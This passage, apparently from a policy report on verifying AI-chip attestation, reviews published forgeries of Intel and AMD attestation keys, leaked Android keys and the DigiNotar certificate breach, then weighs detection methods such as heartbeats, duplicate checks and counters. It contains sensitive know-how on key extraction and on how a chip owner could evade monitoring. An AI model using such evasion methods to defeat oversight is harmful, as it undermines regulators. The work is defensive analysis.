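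The OK came from version 3 of Intel's interface, which Intel's official example used. For the same kind of quote, version 4 returned a warning that the enclave might need extra software protection. That warning could not have helped anyone pick out the forged quote, because genuine quotes from almost every machine got it too. The weakness behind it affected nearly every Intel machine then available, and Intel could not check remotely whether a program contained the protection. Signal, the messaging service, already treated the warning as equivalent to OK.

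The key also let a machine that Intel's service had rejected pass as the desktop model. The team's analysis of Signal gives the clearest example of what a dishonest operator might do with such a key. Signal planned to match users' address books inside an enclave so that its own staff could not read them. An operator with a stolen key could do the matching outside any enclave, read the address books and still pass every user's attestation check.

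Signal's planned system for recovering lost encryption keys would have spread its records over several enclaves that check one another by attestation. A single fake enclave could become the leader and give clients false information, since the others would accept it once its attestation passed their checks. Van Schaik and colleagues reached this conclusion by analysis and did not attack Signal's servers. It casts doubt on the hope that machines checking each other will catch a forger, because each machine relies on signatures the forger can produce.

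This forgery, too, became known because its makers disclosed it. They notified Intel of the underlying findings in October 2019 and published SGAxe in 2020.

### PowerDVD and the first Secret Network break

*SGX.Fail*, a 2022 survey of published attacks, compared eight generations of Intel processors released between 2015 and 2021 and found that one family of leaks affected all eight. Its researchers, some of whom had worked on SGAxe, also built an emulator that runs SGX enclaves outside SGX. With an attestation key, they could run an enclave on almost any computer, including machines with AMD, ARM or Apple processors, and still pass remote attestation.

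They tried this on CyberLink's PowerDVD, then the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. The licensing rules require the program to protect the keys that decrypt the discs, so it handles them in an enclave. When PowerDVD finds no keys on a computer, its enclave sends an attestation to CyberLink's server, which returns the keys if the attestation passes its checks.

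The researchers used Foreshadow, by then a four-year-old attack, to extract an attestation key from an unpatched 2015-generation laptop processor. They replaced the Quoting Enclave with a short Python program that ignored what was really running, filled in the measurement that the server expected and signed the result. CyberLink's server accepted the attestation. The researchers could then watch the enclave at work in debugging mode, which a production enclave normally prevents, and they extracted keys that would let someone copy the discs or play them on any hardware.

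Intel's service correctly gave machines of this kind the status "group out of date", meaning that they had a known vulnerability and needed an update before Intel would trust them again. PowerDVD accepted the status anyway. Most of its customers are ordinary viewers, and the update involves changing the computer's start-up firmware by hand, so refusing old machines would have lost it many users. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting old machines. An export-control office could end up in the same position if it accepted old firmware to keep more chips in its scheme, since a forger could then use any key that had leaked before the fix.

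The survey's other case is famous as a break of the Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $150 million in October 2022. The network runs its programs inside enclaves on many independent computers so that outsiders cannot read the transactions. These computers all share one master secret, the consensus seed, which had not changed since the network launched. A new computer joins by publishing an attestation. If the attestation passes the existing computers' checks, they encrypt the seed for the new computer's enclave and send it.

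The researchers bought a server with a suitable Intel processor and registered it. They didn't need a large deposit, because only computers that propose new blocks had to make one, about $35,100 at the time. The server's attestation was true, since it came from a real enclave running the right software on a processor that Intel still rated as trusted, even though a flaw affecting it was already public. The researchers then exploited the flaw to read the seed out of their own enclave.

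In this case, the network sent its master secret to a genuine enclave and the secret leaked from there, so no one forged a quote. The secret could decrypt past transactions as well as future ones, and the network could not make the old ones private again. To avoid exposing other people, the team decrypted only its own transactions and a digital artwork it had created for the purpose.

They also extracted the server's EPID key. They conjectured that a thief with such a key could join the network from a computer without an enclave by signing a false quote and waiting to receive the seed. No one published a demonstration until three years later.

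### WireTap, TEE.fail and a bot that forged to order

In the physical attacks of 2025, researchers placed a recording device between the processor and a memory module. They relied on the processor always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way. Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025), in *WireTap*, started with SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel's own DCAP verification library accepted quotes signed with the key the researchers had stolen.

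The forum post also reports that the researchers joined the Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the consensus seed. This confirmed the 2022 conjecture, at least on a test network. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks in all. According to SecurityWeek, forged quotes gave them the encryption keys of Secret and Phala, another privacy network, which let them read the data held by programs across each network. The researchers recommended that such networks require some further permission before admitting strangers as trusted members.

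TEE.fail followed four weeks later, on 28 October 2025. It extended the method to servers with newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, according to *Poster*, a short summary of the work (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies attestation keys, from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. One signing operation gave them enough data to recover an attestation key.

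The provisioning key let the team sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, on any computer. The reports could contain measurements that no real virtual machine could produce, as in SGAxe, or the exact measurements of software that a recipient trusts. According to the forum post, the team demonstrated the forgery on the test version of a quote verifier run by Automata, a blockchain company.

The most valuable target was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. It runs in TDX to stop the companies operating its computers from seeing or exploiting pending trades. Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users, and they say the operator could do so undetected. That seems a sensible judgement about BuilderNet's design, but they worked on a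 copy that was not in production, and no monitoring team has tested the claim.

The same stolen key enabled the borrowed NVIDIA report described earlier. The team could have joined the Secret Network with a false quote, but instead read a private key directly from the enclave of a member computer and used it to obtain the master secret. That attack would have worked even if Intel's attestation keys had been impossible to steal.

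The researchers also built an automated bot that produced fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key. It let people obtain a false quote without any equipment or physical access to the processor the key came from. Intel responded on its user forum that verifiers with an updated revocation list should now reject the bot's quotes. The sample verification tool that came with the bot still accepted them because it contained an old copy of the list.

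Intel (2025) still held that SGX and TDX do not promise to resist physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA has a similar exclusion for the H100. These exclusions suit cloud customers better than regulators, who have to consider attacks by the machine's owner. The attacks on record have become more relevant to regulators over time. Someone renting part of an honest owner's machine could attempt Foreshadow, while WireTap and TEE.fail require physical access, which the owner always has.

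Researchers have also spent several years attacking AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines much as TDX does. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root seed of the VCEK, the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, from EPYC Milan server processors. The processor derives a different VCEK from this seed for each firmware version, so that a verifier can insist on updated machines. Someone with the seed could presumably derive the key for the new version too, and sign a report in which a vulnerable machine appears fully updated.

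Results from CPUs do not automatically apply to AI chips. A recording device in a server's memory slot can observe an Intel processor's memory traffic, but an H100's main memory is inside the chip package. An attacker would have to open the package or find a flaw in the software or firmware. However, SGX also looked strong in 2015, and researchers published the Foreshadow attack only after three years of public study.

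### What a key costs to extract

The software attacks mostly took the researchers' time. *SGX.Fail* warns that on vulnerable machines an attacker can often recover attestation keys reliably in seconds. In SGAxe, the last stage of the calculation took seconds on an ordinary laptop. *SGX.Fail* also estimates that stealing keys in bulk to overload Intel's revocation checks would cost $36 million for about 720,000 machines, or $50 a machine.

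Physical attacks used to look too expensive for most attackers. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that can record memory traffic. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Hacker News (2025) puts WireTap at about $1,000, including the logic analyser that records the signals, and Battering RAM at less than $50. Battering RAM is a related attack by a different group that focuses on tampering with memory rather than reading it. These sums are trivial beside the price of a data-centre GPU, so the cost of equipment would not deter an owner with a motive to cheat. The need for skilled people might, because the figures leave out the labour of designing the equipment.

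SecurityWeek and the Ethereum forum post both give an upper limit of 45 minutes for extracting the key with WireTap. For TEE.fail, the forum post gives about 15 minutes, while other reports give three minutes. The team's poster gives no time that would resolve this. The two figures may cover different steps, such as the recording alone or the recording and the calculation together. The difference hardly matters for a monitoring scheme with daily check-ins, since either time would fit easily between two of them.

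The time the machine is out of service matters more to a monitor than the extraction time. Somebody has to switch the server off, fit the device and start the machine again, and the published extraction times appear to begin after that. The first attempt on an unfamiliar machine would also take much longer than a practised demonstration. A verifier should therefore not expect a theft to leave a 15-minute gap. It may see several long outages while the owner learns the method, or none if the owner learns it on an unmonitored machine.

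### How the forgeries became known

The people who forged these quotes told Intel, and in the PowerDVD and Secret Network cases the affected operators as well, before publishing. None of these accounts describes a recipient or monitor noticing a forged quote before the forgers disclosed it. The record therefore contains no measurement of the time to notice, which is the time from the first forged report to the first well-founded suspicion.

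The record is weak evidence about how hard forgeries are to notice. Most of the forged quotes went to a verification service, a test network or a copy of a system that was not in production, where nobody was looking for forgeries. The PowerDVD case comes closest to a field trial because CyberLink's server was in commercial use, but CyberLink had no reason to check anything beyond the attestation result. A forger who wanted to avoid attention would also behave differently from a researcher and would not publish a paper, so any successful secret forgeries would be missing from the record. In its notice about the bot, Intel asks anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine attestation key to report it, which suggests that Intel depends at least partly on outsiders to notice such use.

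| Case | Key or secret taken | False quote signed | Who accepted it | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Attestation key and other keys of Intel's enclaves | Arbitrary local and remote attestation responses | The team's own tests; the abstract names no outside recipient | Researchers reported it to Intel |
| Plundervolt, 2019 | Encryption keys in use inside enclaves | None, according to *SGX.Fail* | Not applicable | Not applicable |
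| SGAxe, 2020 | EPID attestation key of an updated desktop machine | Quote with impossible measurements and a nursery rhyme; false processor model | Intel's attestation service | Researchers reported it to Intel |
| PowerDVD, 2022 | Attestation key of an unpatched laptop processor | CyberLink's enclave, with the real one running outside SGX | CyberLink's key server | Researchers told Intel and CyberLink |
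| Secret Network, 2022 | Consensus seed and the server's EPID key | None; the server's attestation was genuine | Not applicable | Researchers told Intel and the network |
| WireTap, 2025 | Attestation key of a DDR4 server | SGX quotes from a false Quoting Enclave | Intel's verification library; blockchain networks, including Secret's test network | Researchers published it |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Provisioning Certification Key of a fully updated DDR5 server | Arbitrary SGX and TDX quotes, some of them made by a bot | Automata's test verifier; a non-production copy of BuilderNet | Researchers published it |

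## Learning from forged credentials that were caught in use

The people who forged Intel quotes announced it, so their work doesn't show how long a forgery goes undetected when the forgers keep it secret. Two other examples come closer to showing this, because the forgers had reason to stay hidden and the verifiers were doing their ordinary work. Android phones sign attestations much as governed chips would, and people have used leaked phone keys to pass off modified devices as genuine. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, produced validly signed certificates for sites such as Google's, and somebody then used one of them against internet users in Iran.

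### Android keys that many phones share

An Android phone can send an app's operator a signed statement about its secure hardware and the state in which it started up, and the operator can refuse to serve a phone that fails the check. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install an attestation key from Google in each phone at the factory. Google supplied batch keys, each shared by many phones, because a key unique to one phone would let apps recognise that phone wherever it went, according to *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, which develops verification software.

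Some manufacturers failed to protect the attestation keys that each batch of phones shares, and copies leaked. Someone with a copy can use it on another device, whose attestations then pass as a genuine phone's until Google revokes the key. One leaked key lets its holder pass as any phone in the batch, a weakness similar to that of Intel's EPID groups but on a smaller scale.

Accounts differ on who uses leaked keys. A-SIT Plus thinks they mostly suit people who have modified their own phones and want them to pass attestation, and that criminals running large campaigns will find phishing cheaper. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that attackers already use leaked keys to get past the remote identity checks of financial firms. Licel has an interest in this claim because it sells protection against this kind of fraud. Still, the two accounts are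 compatible if the fraudsters are few and choose their targets.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* lists some of the ways leaks are discovered: analysis of attestation data from phones in use, keys posted on social media or other public sites, and reports from security researchers. It does not give the number of leaks found each way or describe what Google's analysts look for in the data. According to A-SIT Plus, Google often revokes a key quickly once people start reusing it at scale. Because phones in a batch normally share a key, sharing alone does not show that a key has leaked. The warning signs are presumably a key on far more phones than its batch contained, or on phones of the wrong make.

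Google revokes a key by adding its certificate's serial number to a public list. Barnes and Willden describe two statuses, permanent revocation and temporary suspension, each with a reason such as a compromised key or a software flaw. The list contains only keys with a problem, so a verifier gets no warning about a key that isn't on it.

Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovery. It usually waits longer if the affected phones can securely get new keys, and the number of phones also affects the timing. Once Google revokes a batch key, honest owners' phones fail attestation along with the forger's. An issuer that gives every chip its own key would have less reason to delay revocation.

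Google counts its "several days" from when it learns of the leak, which leaves out the time it takes to notice. A-SIT Plus relays hobbyist reports, which it treats as anecdotal, that openly traded keys commonly last from "days to a couple of weeks" once they become visible at scale. Licel says it sees maliciously used keys two months earlier on average, apparently meaning before Google revokes them. If so, and if Google needs up to a week to act, the time to notice would average seven or eight weeks. But Licel doesn't describe its sample or method.

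Both figures may be roughly right, because they count from different starting points. The hobbyists count from when a key is in wide circulation, whereas Licel probably counts from the first misuse it sees, which may come well before that. Neither can include a key that nobody ever caught, so both probably understate how long leaked keys keep working. A-SIT Plus advises scepticism about sellers who advertise keys that work for months or years, and warns that many of the keys on offer are already revoked or soon will be.

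Google is moving away from factory-installed keys. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) presented remote provisioning, in which a phone obtains its attestation certificates over the network, as a way to tighten the chain of trust and make it easier to recover. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only this method. Google says the known kind of leak does not affect these keys and that it can revoke one key without cutting off other phones. These are Google's own statements, and the system is much newer than the one it replaces.

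### DigiNotar's missing certificate

The dates in the DigiNotar case are better established because investigators had the company's logs. DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that signs certificates for websites. In 2011, a browser would normally accept a certificate for any site from any authority on its trusted list. An attacker who had a false certificate for Google and could redirect a user's traffic could therefore pose as Google without triggering the browser's usual warning.

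The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the signing servers on 1 July, and produced the first forged certificate on 10 July. The intruder did not have to copy DigiNotar's signing keys, which were kept in a separate hardware module. While an employee's smartcard had a key activated, the intruder could use the compromised servers to make the module sign. The signatures were therefore genuine, as they are when a forger gives a false local report to Intel's real Quoting Enclave.

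DigiNotar discovered some of the forged certificates itself. An automated daily test compared the certificates its servers had issued with the customer records in its back office, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, nine days after the first forgery, it reported a mismatch. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), counts 128 forged certificates found that day, 129 the next day and 75 more that DigiNotar revoked on 27 July. That makes 332, while investigators eventually identified 531. By the end of July the company believed it had contained the incident.

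The certificate that caused the damage covered every address ending in google.com. The intruder had created it on 10 July too, but DigiNotar's system had no record of its serial number, which investigators later found only in a deleted file. The intruder had full administrative rights on the servers and had deleted or altered database entries. This probably explains why the daily test missed the certificate, since comparing two lists cannot reveal an item missing from both.

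When a browser receives a certificate, it can check with the issuer whether the certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's log of these queries shows when the forged Google certificate was used. The first three queries about it came within an hour on 30 July, from an address that investigators linked to the intrusion. (A timeline elsewhere in the final report puts the first query on 27 July.) Large-scale use began shortly after three in the morning on 4 August. By 29 August the server had answered "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses, and about 95 per cent of the queries came from Iran. The server answered "good" because the protocol prescribed that answer for a serial number the issuer didn't recognise.

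Besides the usual checks, Google's Chrome browser compared certificates for Google's sites with its own record of what they should contain, a method called certificate pinning. This check led Chrome to block the connection of a Gmail user in Iran, who posted the browser's warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. Prins dates the detection to 27 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, after the Dutch government's computer emergency team had contacted it.

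The time to notice was therefore 24 days from the start of the mass interception, or 29 days from the intruder's first test. Chrome could block the false certificate at the first connection from any browser that had its check, but weeks passed before a user published the warning. After that, the time to reject was about a day for software that checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar. Programs that did not do this had to wait for their makers to act, and Chrome added a list of forged serial numbers on 31 August.

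### Evidence that nobody compared

On 30 July, DigiNotar's server logged a query about a serial number missing from the company's records. If someone had compared the log with those records that day, DigiNotar would have had reason for suspicion nearly five days before the mass interception began.

Total traffic would have been a much weaker clue. The server answered about 27 million queries in the four months that Fox-IT examined. From 4 August, about 25,000 queries a day were for the Google certificate. That was roughly a tenth of the normal load, and a busy operator could easily have mistaken it for growth. To see the forgery, DigiNotar had to sort the queries by serial number and look up each number.

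Fox-IT set up a monitor that did this on 30 August. On 1 September DigiNotar changed its server to answer "revoked" for any serial number not in its records. Prins cautions that some unknown serial numbers may come from bogus queries, such as those sent by security researchers, and that a thorough attacker could get round the monitoring altogether.

The log did show one forgery in use before August. On 28 July DigiNotar found that a computer at an address in Iran had checked a forged Yahoo certificate, which the company had revoked the day before, but DigiNotar still believed the incident was under control. *Operation Black Tulip*, a commentary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to customers or government authorities. DigiNotar had known of forged certificates for 41 days when it revoked the one for Google. If it had told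 browser makers in July, they could have treated every DigiNotar certificate with suspicion before the mass interception began.

Browser makers later adopted a system that can expose forged certificates even when the issuer keeps faulty records or stays silent. Under Certificate Transparency, which the internet's standards body first published in 2013, certificates go into public logs that operators can add to but not secretly rewrite. Since 2018 Chrome has required proof of logging for newly issued certificates from public authorities. The logs help only if someone checks them, but a website owner who does can spot an unauthorized certificate soon after it is issued, before anyone uses it on a victim. If Chrome had required logging in 2011, the forger would have had to log the Google certificate publicly around 10 July, or Chrome would have rejected it.

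| Forgery | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time | Signal that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar certificates found by the company | 10 July 2011, first issue | 19 July, mismatch in the daily test | 9 days | Issuer's comparison with its customer records |
| DigiNotar's Google certificate, from the first test | 30 July, first query in the log | 28 August, warning made public | 29 days | Chrome's own record, and a user who reported it |
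| The same certificate, from mass use | 4 August | 28 August | 24 days | The same |
| Openly traded Android keys | Key becomes visible at scale | Revocation | Days to a couple of weeks, on anecdotal reports | Heavy reuse, probably with public postings |
| Android keys in malicious use | Licel's first sighting | Apparently revocation | Two months on average, on Licel's claim | Licel does not say |

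Only the DigiNotar rows measure the time to notice. The Android rows run to revocation and so include the days Google takes to act.

### Why a chip owner may produce neither signal

Heavy reuse exposed the forged Google certificate because it reached nearly 300,000 addresses, and it took only one user whose browser could detect the forgery to publish a warning. A chip owner who forges daily reports for five chips sends 1,825 in a year, all to the same verifier. If that verifier has no independent way to check them, sending more reports does not put them in front of anyone who does.

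Traders in Android keys also draw attention to themselves by advertising. An owner who forges only its own chips' reports has no reason to show the key to anyone. An outsider who sold forged reports, as the TEE.fail bot could have done, would face the same risks as the traders.

Per-chip keys should make an outsider's reuse of a key easier to detect than on Android, where many phones legitimately share one. That advantage disappears when the chip's owner forges the reports, because the real chip sends none.

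The independent records in the DigiNotar case are less useful for detecting a stolen chip key. Chrome's pinned record, DigiNotar's list of known serial numbers and today's public logs all concern which certificates ought to exist, so they expose a certificate that the right party never ordered. A stolen chip key comes with a genuine certificate from the manufacturer, which would match a pinned record, appear on the issuer's list and belong in a public log. A regulator's registry of chips and their keys has the same limitation.

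Such records would still be useful against a different attack. If someone misused the manufacturer's provisioning authority to create certificates for chips that don't exist, comparing the certificates with production records could expose the forgeries, much as DigiNotar's daily test did. A log could also help after a device identity key is stolen, provided the scheme registered each new attestation key when the genuine chip created it.

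To expose a false report signed with the right key, a verifier needs a record of the chip's condition or whereabouts that the forger does not control. An inspector's visit or an electricity meter run by someone other than the owner could supply one. Chrome's record was useful because it came from Google and the intruder at DigiNotar could not edit it. Checking readings from the owner's server against each other gives much weaker protection.

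DigiNotar's failures also suggest some cheap precautions that require no new hardware. Its daily test was broken when the forgeries began, so a monitoring office should treat a failed check as an incident in itself. DigiNotar's logs were on the servers being attacked, where the intruder could alter them, so the office should keep raw reports where neither the owner nor the manufacturer can change them. It should also require manufacturers to disclose a suspected key compromise within days.

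The dates above are a poor guide to how long a careful owner's forgery would last, because they come from forgeries that somebody caught. With daily check-ins, an owner could send 24 false reports per chip in 24 days and about 60 in two months. A small forgery could last far longer. DigiNotar's logs contain eight other unknown serial numbers, first queried between 10 and 23 July, for which the server also answered "good". The eight drew only 545 queries in total. Four also appeared in databases on the compromised servers, so bogus queries are a less likely explanation for those four. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the eight may have served small-scale interceptions or the attacker's own tests, but they never found the matching certificates and could not tell which websites the certificates covered.

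## Checking the reports for gaps and contradictions

An owner who forges reports for his own chips has no reason to show them to anyone but the verifier, so the verifier has to start with the reports. Stealing the key sometimes leaves a gap in the series of reports, and a forged report sometimes contradicts an earlier one or one received elsewhere. The verifier can find these gaps and contradictions with only the reporting schedule, the chip's specification and an archive of past reports. Judging whether a year of temperature readings looks natural is a different kind of test that requires a statistical model of the chip.

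### The outage during the theft

A missed report may alert the verifier to the theft before any forged report exists. If a thief has to switch the chip off to extract its key, the chip cannot send reports during the outage. Let d be the length of the outage and T the time between scheduled reports. If the outage begins at a moment unrelated to the schedule, the chip misses at least one report with probability d/T when d is at most T, and with certainty when d is longer.

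Published times for extracting a key in the recent physical attacks on Intel servers range from about 15 minutes to at most 45. If a chip reports daily, a 45-minute outage would coincide with a scheduled report 3 per cent of the time. If it reports hourly, the figure is 75 per cent. For a 15-minute outage, the figures are 1 per cent and 25 per cent.

Real outages would probably last longer, because the published times may leave out the preparation. Opening the chip package would take longer still. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), in *DARPA* (the name of their protocol, unrelated to the US defence agency), estimate that such attacks on small devices take from several hours to weeks. The table gives the chance that a theft started at a random moment makes the chip miss a report.

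| Length of outage | Daily, at a fixed time | Hourly, at a fixed time | Hourly on average, at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1% | 25% | 22% |
| 45 minutes | 3% | 75% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 100% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters because an owner knows the schedule. If reports are due at the same time each day, he can switch the chip off just after one and have almost 24 hours before the next, so the chance of detecting a 45-minute outage falls from 3 per cent to zero. If the verifier instead sends challenges at random moments, once per T on average, the owner can't time an outage to avoid them. An outage of length d contains at least one challenge with probability 1 − e^(−d/T), whenever it starts. For a 45-minute outage and one challenge per hour on average, that is about 53 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a fixed hourly schedule, because random challenges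 sometimes leave long gaps.

The verifier also has to decide how late an answer may be. If it gives every chip an extra hour in case of network trouble, a 45-minute outage won't appear in the record.

A missed report is weak evidence of theft because chips go offline for many ordinary reasons. Suppose 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 chips, roughly the number NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers, goes offline long enough to miss a report each day. The verifier then has 1,000 gaps to explain every day and 365,000 a year. Even if thieves extracted ten keys a year and every theft left a gap, only about one gap in 36,500 would come from a theft. An office that could investigate ten gaps a day would look into 1 per cent of them. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption, and a regulator should measure the real rate before relying on this check.

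Sorting the gaps by size and duration helps a little, because a power cut stops reports from a whole site at once and a crashed machine may come back in minutes. But AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so a thief who opens one server stops reports from all eight, and the gap looks the same as one caused by a repair.

Missed reports can therefore point to either kind of theft, though they are more useful against an outsider. An honest owner who learns that his server stopped reporting when no work was planned has good reason to find out why, but a dishonest owner can explain the gap with a false maintenance record.

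### Heartbeats

Ibrahim and colleagues built their protocol on the same idea. It is meant for networks of cheap devices, such as sensors around a factory, that people seldom inspect. At regular intervals each device signs a short timestamped message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its neighbours, which check, log and forward it. Later the verifier collects all the logs and looks for missing heartbeats. A thief who has extracted a device's key can sign the heartbeats the device missed, but by then the other devices have logged it as absent.

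This works only if heartbeats come more often than the quickest possible theft takes. The longest absence that can go unrecorded is

t_hb + 2δ + t_tx

where t_hb is the interval between heartbeats, δ is the largest difference between any two devices' clocks and t_tx is the longest time a message takes to arrive. If the quickest theft takes 15 minutes, the clocks agree to within a second and messages arrive within ten seconds, the interval has to be shorter than 14 minutes and 48 seconds. Under daily check-ins, the same rule would protect only against thefts that take more than a day.

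One server could handle reports at such a short interval. If 100,000 chips each reported every 14 minutes, it would have to check about 120 signatures a second. The harder part would be explaining missed reports, because any reboot or network fault longer than 15 minutes would count as a possible theft.

If the logs are complete, no device was away long enough for a thief to capture it. If a heartbeat is missing, a thief may have captured the device, but the device may also have failed or lost its connection, or the message may not have arrived. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms because they want to detect every capture.

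They also found a flaw in their first design. Malware that tampers with the clocks on the other devices can make them accept a heartbeat that arrives hours late, so each device needs a clock that software cannot change. A central verifier can rely on its own clock, but it must also record late reports as late. If late reports could fill a gap, the thief could use the stolen key to sign the missing ones. A scheme in which the owner's server stored reports and uploaded them in batches would have this weakness from the start.

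The protocol needs at least one device that the thief has not captured, to keep an honest log. An owner who holds every chip in the network might capture them all, so the log should be on the regulator's own server. The protocol also doesn't cover attacks that read the key from a running device, for instance through its power consumption, because these cause no absence. A theft through a software flaw, as in Foreshadow, need not cause one either. *slimIoT* (2018) counted only three schemes, DARPA among them, for attesting groups of devices that considered physical attacks alongside remote ones.

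Heartbeats cannot reveal a theft that happened before they began, whether the thief is an outsider or the future owner. Ibrahim and colleagues assume that someone, perhaps the administrator, installs each device's key before deployment. A commercial GPU gets its identity key at the factory, then passes through distributors, server makers, freight companies and perhaps an earlier owner before it sends its first report. Anyone who has the chip during that time can take their time extracting the key.

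The verifier can reduce this risk by enrolling chips early. It could also have each chip generate a new secret at enrolment, which would make a copied factory key less useful to a reseller who no longer has the chip. But if whoever copied the key also installs the chip, they can extract the new secret too, or answer the enrolment request in the chip's place.

### Impossible values and duplicate identities

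Once forged reports start arriving, the verifier can look for contradictions. In *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017) prove that an observer can be certain someone has misused a secret only if it receives a message that no honest party could have sent, receives messages that could not all belong to one honest history, or sees the result of an action that it knows it never took. They wanted detection without false alarms, so that a computer could revoke the key without waiting for a human.

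Impossible messages are the easiest to detect. A verifier that compares measurements with reference values would reject the impossible TDX quote from TEE.fail. It could also reject a signed health report that lists a firmware version the manufacturer never released, or more memory in use than the chip has.

The verifier can also compare each report with the previous one. A chip's total operating hours can't fall, and they can't rise by 30 between two reports sent a day apart. The manufacturer would have to say which totals carry over after a firmware update or a repair, or the verifier will accuse honest owners of forgery. These checks can catch both outsiders and owners, but only when the forger makes a mistake. A careful forger will copy valid reference values and calculate totals that are consistent with earlier reports.

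A forger who avoids these mistakes may still be caught if the real chip keeps reporting, because the verifier will receive extra check-ins. An extra check-in isn't proof until the verifier rules out that the chip resent a message after a network failure. If the two messages differ, for example in firmware version or error count, resending doesn't explain the extra one.

Reports from one chip identity in two distant places are even stronger evidence that the key has been copied, provided the verifier measures delay. Suppose landmark servers in Singapore and Frankfurt each receive an answer signed with the same chip's key within 5 milliseconds of sending a challenge, and the two answers come ten minutes apart. At the speed of light in fibre, each signer was within about 500 kilometres of its landmark. The cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart, too far for one chip to travel in ten minutes,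 so unless a landmark is faulty or dishonest, two devices hold the key. Internet addresses alone would not prove this, because an owner can route traffic through another country. Rerouting can't defeat the delay test, because it only adds delay and so can't make a distant chip seem close.

Checking for duplicates catches outsider theft only if the same verifier sees both the genuine and the forged reports. An outsider who wants to deceive a cloud customer may never send the regulator anything. Milner and colleagues advise designers to spread evidence as widely as they can, so that it reaches somebody who can see the contradiction. For chips, customers could forward the attestations they receive to a shared log. Each chip also needs its own key, because a second user of a shared key wouldn't prove theft.

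A duplicate exposes owner forgery only if the owner uses one key for several machines or lets the real chip go on reporting.

The owner can sometimes detect a forgery that the verifier can't. The verifier might receive a single valid check-in for chip 417 and find nothing wrong, while the chip's honest owner knows it was in a crate that day. Milner and colleagues point to Gmail's list of current sessions, which lets a user spot a login she didn't make, though they add that users often ignore such information. A monitoring office could send each owner a regular statement of the reports it has accepted. The owner's software could automatically compare the statement with its own log, so the check wouldn't depend on people paying attention. The statements would cost almost nothing, but they would be useless against an owner who had forged the reports himself.

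### Counters that run backwards

A thief can time his reports so that they do not conflict with the real chip's. One defence is to have the chip number its reports. Website logins already use this method, with discouraging results.

WebAuthn is the standard for logging in with a security key, a small device that holds a private key, or with a passkey stored on a phone or computer. The website sends a random challenge and the device signs it, much as in attestation. The signed message also contains a number called the signature counter. Once a website has seen a nonzero value, every later value from that login key has to be higher.

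Suppose a thief copies a security key when its counter is at 40. He logs in with the number 41, and the website stores it. When the owner next logs in, her key also signs 41, and the website detects that the number has not risen. Under the rule quoted in the design notes for Shibboleth, a login software package, the website should treat the repeated number as a sign that two copies of the private key may be in use, but may either accept or refuse the login.

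The honest owner's login set off the alarm in this example. According to the working-group discussion *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter not increasing?*, the WebAuthn standard includes a warning that a mismatch does not show whether the clone or the original made the latest login. As that title suggests, two logins close together can also cause a mismatch without a thief.

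ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) explains that refusing a login over a counter mismatch is pointless if the website does nothing else. The attacker adds one to the counter and tries again, while an ordinary user assumes that something glitched and also tries again. To benefit, the website has to lock the account, investigate and at least replace the security key. Every website that the post's author has seen checking the counter treated a mismatch as a passing error, and he has never heard of a counter catching an attack.

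Miller (2026), who maintains two WebAuthn software libraries, found it hard to believe that anyone meaningfully enforces the check, and suggested that the working group discuss whether to keep requiring it. The check also applies less and less widely, because passkeys synchronised between devices never have counters. All the devices would have to agree on the current value. A device without a counter always sends zero, which the rule allows.

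This doesn't prove that counters can't work. ImperialViolet calls cloning a security key a rather far-fetched scenario, so the lack of detected clones may mean that hardly anyone makes them. It may also mean that nobody looks for them. A regulator would avoid the main failure by treating a repeated number as a reason to inspect the chip.

The regulator could also set a stricter rule that each number be exactly one more than the last, if the chip had a counter that advanced only for reports to the regulator. Many security keys use one counter for all websites, so the numbers any one website receives can jump. If the owner in the example had used her key elsewhere three times before she came back, her device would have signed 44, which is higher than the thief's 41, and the website would have detected nothing. Under the stricter rule, a lost message would leave a skipped number, and the chip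 would have to store recent reports so that it could resend the missing one.

Counters reveal an outsider's forged reports as soon as the real chip reports again. An owner can avoid detection by stopping the chip from reporting and continuing the count in the forged reports.

### Why the counter belongs inside the chip

The location of the counter also matters, because if it runs in software on the owner's server, the owner may be able to run two copies of it. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in SGX. Whoever controls a computer's operating system can start two copies of the same enclave on it. Both are genuine and get true quotes with the same measurement. Without stealing a key or forging anything, the operator can then send some customers to one copy and some to the other, so that each group sees a different history.

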